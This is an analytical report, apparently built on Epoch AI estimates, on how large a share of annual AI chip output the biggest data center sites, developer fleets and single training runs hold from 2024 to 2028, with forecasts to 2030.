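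Measured by power, the largest site's share stayed level. Papillion's 237 megawatts were 4.4 percent of the power needed to run a year's chips. New Carlisle's share was 4.0 percent in June 2025. Colossus 2's share was 3.9 percent in November 2026, if the power of chips sold kept growing 2.2-fold a year. These differences are well within the margin of error for a single site's IT power, which Epoch AI puts at a factor of 1.4.

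The result depends heavily on Papillion. The campus had about 340 H100e per megawatt in 2024, less than half as many as Colossus 1, because Google had filled it with slower TPUs. With Colossus 1 as the starting point, the power share rises from 2.6 to 3.9 percent, growing about 20 percent a year.

H100e is still the better unit for measuring how much of the industry's computing power a single site holds. But power data show that in 2024 a company was already willing to put more than 4 percent of a year's chips, measured by electricity use, on one campus. The rise in the largest site's share since then comes as much from which chips the largest sites contain as from a new willingness to build on a huge scale.

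Together, the tests suggest that the largest site's share has risen by between 15 and 30 percent a year since 2024. A level share is less likely but quite possible. A falling share is hard to reconcile with the evidence measured in H100e, since it would require several errors in the same direction.

### The likely fall in 2027

AI chip output will keep growing during the months when Epoch AI expects no site to clearly exceed Colossus 2. The largest site's share should therefore fall unless xAI expands much faster than Epoch AI projects.

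The next table combines Epoch AI's construction forecasts with two assumptions about chip sales. One is that growth continues at its recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, and the other is that output only doubles each year from the end of 2026.

| Date | Largest site expected | H100e | Share if output grows 2.5-fold | Share if output doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.48 million | 4.5% | 4.5% |
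| February 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million | 4.4% | 4.6% |
| September 2027 | Colossus 2 | 1.82 million | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million | 2.4% | 3.0% |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids | 2.25 million | 2.7% | 3.4% |
| January 2028 | Meta Hyperion | 3.7 million | 3.5% | 4.7% |

If sales kept growing at the recent rate, the share would fall by almost half in a year, to 2.4 percent, slightly below its level in September 2024. The largest site's capacity would also fall far below its trend. By late November 2026, Colossus 2 was almost exactly on the line that Epoch AI had fitted in June, which gives about 1.4 million H100e for that date. For September 2027 the line gives nearly 4 million, more than twice what Epoch AI expects any site to have by then.

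The share could fall less if Colossus 2 grows larger than the table assumes. The table assumes that the chips xAI added by November are an early part of the increase that Epoch AI projected for February 2027. If they are in addition to that increase, the site would reach about 2.2 million H100e, and its share in September 2027 would be 3.3 percent, assuming sales grow 2.5-fold.

If xAI met Musk's December 2026 target for Colossus 2, equal to 3.06 million H100e, the largest site's share would not fall. Even if xAI reached the target nine months late, in September 2027, Colossus 2 would have 4.6 percent of yearly output. The future share therefore depends as much on power supplies in Memphis as on any site now under construction elsewhere.

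In June, Epoch AI expected QTS Cedar Rapids, in Iowa, to have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027, which would have brought the share back to 4.2 percent. On 30 October 2026, Epoch AI cut its projection for the finished site to 2.25 million H100e and named Meta as the probable owner of the chips. Most of the expected recovery in the share now depends on a single site, Meta's Hyperion.

Cedar Rapids also shows how easily these dates slip. In the June data, it was due to have 990,000 H100e running by 15 November 2026. That would have made it the third-largest site in the world, but in late November it was not among the five largest, the smallest of which had 769,000. Epoch AI considers delays more likely than early openings.

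The June data projected that Hyperion would have no computing power at the start of December 2026 and 3.7 million H100e thirteen months later. No site has yet added half that much in a year. If Hyperion opened six months late, in the summer of 2028, its share would then be about 2.2 percent, assuming 2.5-fold growth in sales.

Hyperion's contribution also depends on which chips Meta installs. Epoch AI projects that the finished site will have 1,632 megawatts of IT power. To reach 3.7 million H100e, it would need about 2,270 H100e per megawatt, almost twice as many as Colossus 2 has. That would require Nvidia's new Rubin chips. With the Blackwell chips that xAI uses, the same power would support only 1.9 million H100e, and the share in early 2028 would be 1.8 percent.

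Rubin will raise world output as well. The revised chip counts for Cedar Rapids imply that each Rubin provides about 8.8 H100e, three and a half times as much as a B300. If Nvidia sold the same number of chips but half were Rubins instead of B300s, the computing power it sold would more than double. A builder that gets Rubin early gains share, as xAI did with the H100, but the gain fades as other buyers receive the same chips.

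For this reason, 2.5-fold growth may be too low for 2027. If Rubin pushed growth to threefold, Hyperion would open with 2.8 percent of yearly output. Other evidence suggests slower growth. According to Fierce Network, Broadcom's chief executive talked of its AI business possibly doubling in 2027, after more than tripling in the year to the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Computing power may not double when revenue does, since the price per H100e can change, but a doubling of revenue fits the lower assumption in the table better than the higher one.

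The largest site's share seems unlikely to rise far above its 2026 level before the spring of 2028. Epoch AI reviewed every known site that could plausibly set a size record by then and concluded that the record was unlikely to grow faster than its current trend. On that trend, the largest site would reach about 5.3 million H100e in January 2028. That would be 5.1 percent of yearly output if sales kept growing 2.5-fold, slightly less than Colossus 2's share in June 2026.

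## Whole fleets, linked sites and single training runs

At its peak in June 2026, the largest site held about 5 percent of a year's AI chips. Much of the rest runs in other data centers for the same few developers. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e, or 13 percent of that year's output, although none of its known sites had more than 3 percent. A single training run is usually much smaller than a site. The largest site's size is therefore a reasonable guide to the biggest run one place can support, but not to a developer's total computing power.

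### Who uses the other chips

Epoch AI compares fleets with all the AI chips running at a given time, rather than with one year's sales. At the end of 2025, 12 million to 16 million H100 equivalents were running. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of this capacity, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20 to 30 percent. The total was probably still under half with the AI labs inside Google and Meta included.

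In September, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) replaced these rough figures with a separate estimate for each developer. The table combines these estimates with the 2024 figures from the explorer's documentation, on the assumption that 16 million H100e were running at the end of 2025.

| Developer | H100e, end of 2024 | H100e, end of 2025 | 90 percent range for 2025 | Share of running chips, end of 2025 |
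|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

If installation took two quarters rather than one, the share would be 51 percent (the same total divided by 12 million). But a longer delay would also mean fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips were running, which would lower the share to about 47 percent, so the May conclusion still holds.

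Google and Meta use many of their chips for other purposes. Google had about 3.4 million H100e running, and its finance chief has said around half of its AI computing serves Google Cloud. Some of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's work takes up 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, or 46 percent overall. That leaves 1.8 million H100e for cloud customers and products such as search and advertising. Meta uses roughly half of its 1.7 million H100e to recommend posts and choose ads.

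These other uses at Google and Meta come to about 17 percent of the world's running chips, but the table already counts the Google chips that Anthropic rents. That leaves about 45 percent for everyone else. Nobody has published a full breakdown of this share, but according to Epoch AI it probably includes smaller language model developers, companies that run freely downloadable models, and work on images, biology and robotics. Chinese companies also own part of it.

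Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. They rent out much of it, but according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, it is quite unclear how they divide it among cloud rental, their own AI labs and their other products.

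The chips are also spread over many places. Epoch AI calculates that the data center database covered 5.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026, or 26 percent of the world's running capacity. Epoch's researchers look for the largest sites first, so most of the other 74 percent is probably in smaller ones.

### How a fleet can outgrow its sites

Of the five developers, only OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that the capacity OpenAI added each year held the mix of chips Nvidia had been selling shortly before. This gives estimates of 103,000, 386,000 and 1,743,000 H100e for the three dates, or roughly fourfold growth each year.

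The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, but OpenAI's fleet grew faster, so its share of that stock rose. As a share of the same year's AI chip output, which is how sites are measured, the fleet rose from 7.3 percent in 2024 to 13.1 percent in 2025.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI listed OpenAI as a user of Fairwater Atlanta (388,000 H100e), Abilene (255,000) and two older Microsoft sites, Goodyear (about 210,000) and Project Osmium (about 150,000). Together the four sites had about 1 million H100e, some of which Microsoft used itself. Fairwater Atlanta, the largest, had 2.9 percent of yearly output. A developer can therefore raise its share of the world's chips by adding sites, even if the largest site's share stays level.

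OpenAI's share may have risen less in 2025 than the power figures imply. Epoch AI also estimated the fleet from OpenAI's reported cloud spending, $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. That method gives almost the same fleet for 2025 (1.64 million H100e) but a larger one for 2024 (506,000). By that estimate, the fleet grew 3.2-fold in 2025, no faster than the world's running capacity. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI published them directly, while the spending method needs more assumptions.

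The pattern may also be recent. OpenAI's fleet grew 3.7-fold in 2024, but the world's running capacity grew nearly fivefold, based on quarterly sales figures. On those figures, OpenAI's share would have fallen from about 10 percent to 8 percent before recovering to 11 percent. The early figures are uncertain because "0.2 gigawatts" could be anything from 0.15 to 0.25, and the sales data leave out chips sold before 2022.

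Developers also differ in how much of their fleet is in one place. At the end of 2025, xAI's two Memphis sites held about 90 percent of its fleet, New Carlisle held 40 percent of Anthropic's, and no known site held more than 22 percent of OpenAI's. Ranking developers by their largest site rather than their whole fleet would therefore have put xAI much too high.

In November 2026, xAI's two sites had 1.75 million H100e, but Anthropic was renting all of Colossus 1. Google was to rent 110,000 more GPUs under a contract that began in October, probably Blackwells equivalent to about 280,000 H100e. That would leave at most 1.2 million H100e for xAI and its other tenants. xAI therefore owned the world's largest site but had less computing power for its own models than OpenAI had used eleven months earlier.

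Epoch AI has not yet estimated the fleets for the end of 2026. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on computing that year, three times as much as in 2025. If its fleet grew three- to fourfold, it would have 5.2 million to 7.0 million H100e in December, or 12 to 17 percent of the roughly 42 million running. Anthropic may be catching up. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, and that its spending is growing fourfold a year while OpenAI's is growing threefold.

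Such growth cannot continue indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers start with a combined 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow a third faster than the total. They would have about 80 percent within five years, and after that their fleets could not grow much faster than chip production.

### Counting linked sites as one

Training one model at several sites is difficult because the chips have to keep exchanging results. In ordinary training, each group of chips processes part of a batch of data, and the groups combine their corrections to the model before starting the next batch.

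Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated what training one model across distant sites would require. A signal would take 55 milliseconds to travel around an 11,000-kilometer fiber loop joining the main US data centers, and each exchange of data between the sites would need two trips. A 300-day run would still have time for 240 million exchanges. The amount of data is a bigger problem. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one exchange through a single fast switch would take about five seconds. But companies can install more switches and fiber, and the cost would be modest compared with that of the chips. The study concluded that supplying enough power would be harder than connecting the sites.

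Another approach is to exchange data less often. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes how Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions. Each group of chips worked largely on its own, so the links needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, about what existing connections between data centers can provide. Training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional methods of synchronizing distant chips. Google actually carried out this training run, but it only simulated its comparison of the bandwidth that eight data centers would need.

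The model was also small. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) reports that the largest training jobs involve trillions of parameters, which is at least 80 times as many. Google reportedly trained a much larger model, Gemini Ultra, across multiple data centers, but the distance between them is unclear.

Microsoft has made the strongest claims about linked sites. It describes each Fairwater data center as a single cluster and says it has laid or repurposed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network that joins them. When Microsoft announced the Atlanta site in November 2025, it described a network of sites supporting one training job.

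According to Epoch AI, however, the Wisconsin site had no AI chips running until April 2026, so it could not have been sharing a large training job with Atlanta when Microsoft made the announcement. The two sites could have shared one since, but Microsoft does not name a model trained on both in either of its two accounts. The network is useful even without a shared job, because Microsoft can use it to send different kinds of work to whichever site has free chips. Epoch AI judged in June 2026 that clusters spanning several campuses were uncommon and that companies had demonstrated them only below the scale of the largest sites.

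The next table shows what would happen to the share if each group of sites counted as one cluster.

| Sites counted together | Date | H100e | Share of yearly output | Largest single site at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Papillion, Omaha and Council Bluffs | November 2024 | 183,000 | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| Microsoft's two Fairwater sites | June 2026 | 1,215,000 | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| 15 Google campuses | September 2026 | 2,170,000 (partly projected) | 8.3% | 4.3% |
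| Microsoft's two Fairwater sites | November 2026 | 1,215,000 | 3.7% | 4.5% |

Counting linked sites as one cluster changes the early figures more than the late ones. Google's three Omaha-area campuses together had more computing power in late 2024 than any single site. By November 2026, Colossus 2 alone was larger than both Fairwater sites combined. If the Omaha campuses did work as one cluster, the largest cluster's share rose from 3.4 to 4.5 percent in two years, or about 14 percent a year, which is half the rate calculated for single sites.

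The row for 15 campuses gives an upper limit, since no one has shown that Google can use them all for one job. Still, a ranking of individual sites can badly underrate a company that spreads its chips out. The largest of the 15, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had only about 310,000 H100e, or 1.2 percent of yearly output.

### How many chips one run uses

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The time such a run takes depends on the number of chips and on their utilization, the fraction of their peak speed that goes into useful work:

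time = operations ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second × utilization)

Suppose xAI used all 200,000 GPUs that Colossus 1 had in early 2025, at 35 percent utilization. In the 16-bit format common in training, an H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, half its 8-bit rating. The run would then take

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35) ≈ 7.2 million seconds, or about 12 weeks.

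With 8-bit arithmetic throughout, it would take six weeks.

This calculation shows that Colossus 1 was large enough for the run, but not how many chips xAI used. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, about 20 weeks after the site reached 200,000 GPUs by Epoch AI's estimate. Over those 20 weeks, 120,000 chips could have performed the same number of operations. Developers also train a model in several stages, possibly months apart and on different numbers of chips, and a total for the whole model combines them.

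If xAI did use 200,000 H100s at once, the run occupied chips equal to 2.8 percent of yearly output. But it occupied them for less than three months, so it used only about 0.6 percent of the computing that a year's output of chips could do in twelve months at the same utilization.

Other developers have disclosed chip counts for a few large runs, and most were far smaller than the largest sites of their time.

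| Model | Chips in the run | Yearly output at about that time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | about 20,000 A100s | 0.28 million H100e | 2.2% |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | 20,000 H100s | 2.97 million | 0.7% |
| Llama 3 405B (Meta) | 16,000 H100s | 2.97 million | 0.5% |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta) | 32,000 H100s | 7.10 million | 0.5% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 200,000 H100s (assumed) | 7.10 million | 2.8% |

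The GPT-4 count comes from analysts, not OpenAI. Behemoth, which Meta never released, used a quarter of the chips in Meta's 129,000-GPU cluster. A site can therefore have several times as many chips as a training run there uses.

Developers have almost certainly done larger training runs since Grok 4, but, as with GPT-6 Astra, they have published too little to measure them. Epoch AI's list may also be out of date, because it still ranks New Carlisle as the largest data center, a position the site lost in June 2026.

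Epoch AI finds that the computing used to train leading models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued from Grok 4, a leading model's training run in November 2026 would take roughly 4 × 10²⁷ operations. Under the same assumptions as before, Colossus 2 could complete that run in about 14 weeks if xAI had the whole site to itself.

The fivefold growth of training runs is faster than the 3.3-fold growth of the largest site, so it cannot continue for long without some other change. Developers could use more of each site, train for longer, switch to 8-bit arithmetic or spread runs over several sites.

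### The share assumed in forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study assumed that a single lab could get at most about 20 percent of total chip production and would have between 10 and 40 percent of all data center GPUs at any time. It also assumed that about 80 percent of a lab's chips would be available for training, in runs lasting two to nine months. Multiplying the 10 to 40 percent share by 80 percent gives 8 to 32 percent of the world's data center GPUs for one run.

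The study allowed a training run to span several sites, so the lab's share should be compared with a developer's whole fleet, not a single site. OpenAI had 11 percent of running chips at the end of 2025, near the bottom of the 10 to 40 percent range. It added 1.36 million H100e that year, equal to 10 percent of chip output, which is half of the study's maximum. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, but DeepMind used less than half of that.

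The assumption that 80 percent of the chips would be available for training looks too high so far. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its computing to serve users and the other half for research and development. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final training of models. If that was still true in 2025, final training took less than a quarter of OpenAI's fleet on average, or under 3 percent of the world's running chips. A single run could have used more than that for a few weeks.

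A forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. The study calculated that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations in 2030 would need almost 20 million H100e, a fifth of an assumed world production of 100 million. A site with Colossus 2's current 4.5 percent share would have 4.5 million, enough for less than a quarter of that run in the same time. A developer would need about twice OpenAI's 2025 share of output to do the whole run, and would have to use nearly all of those chips to train one model, probably at several sites.
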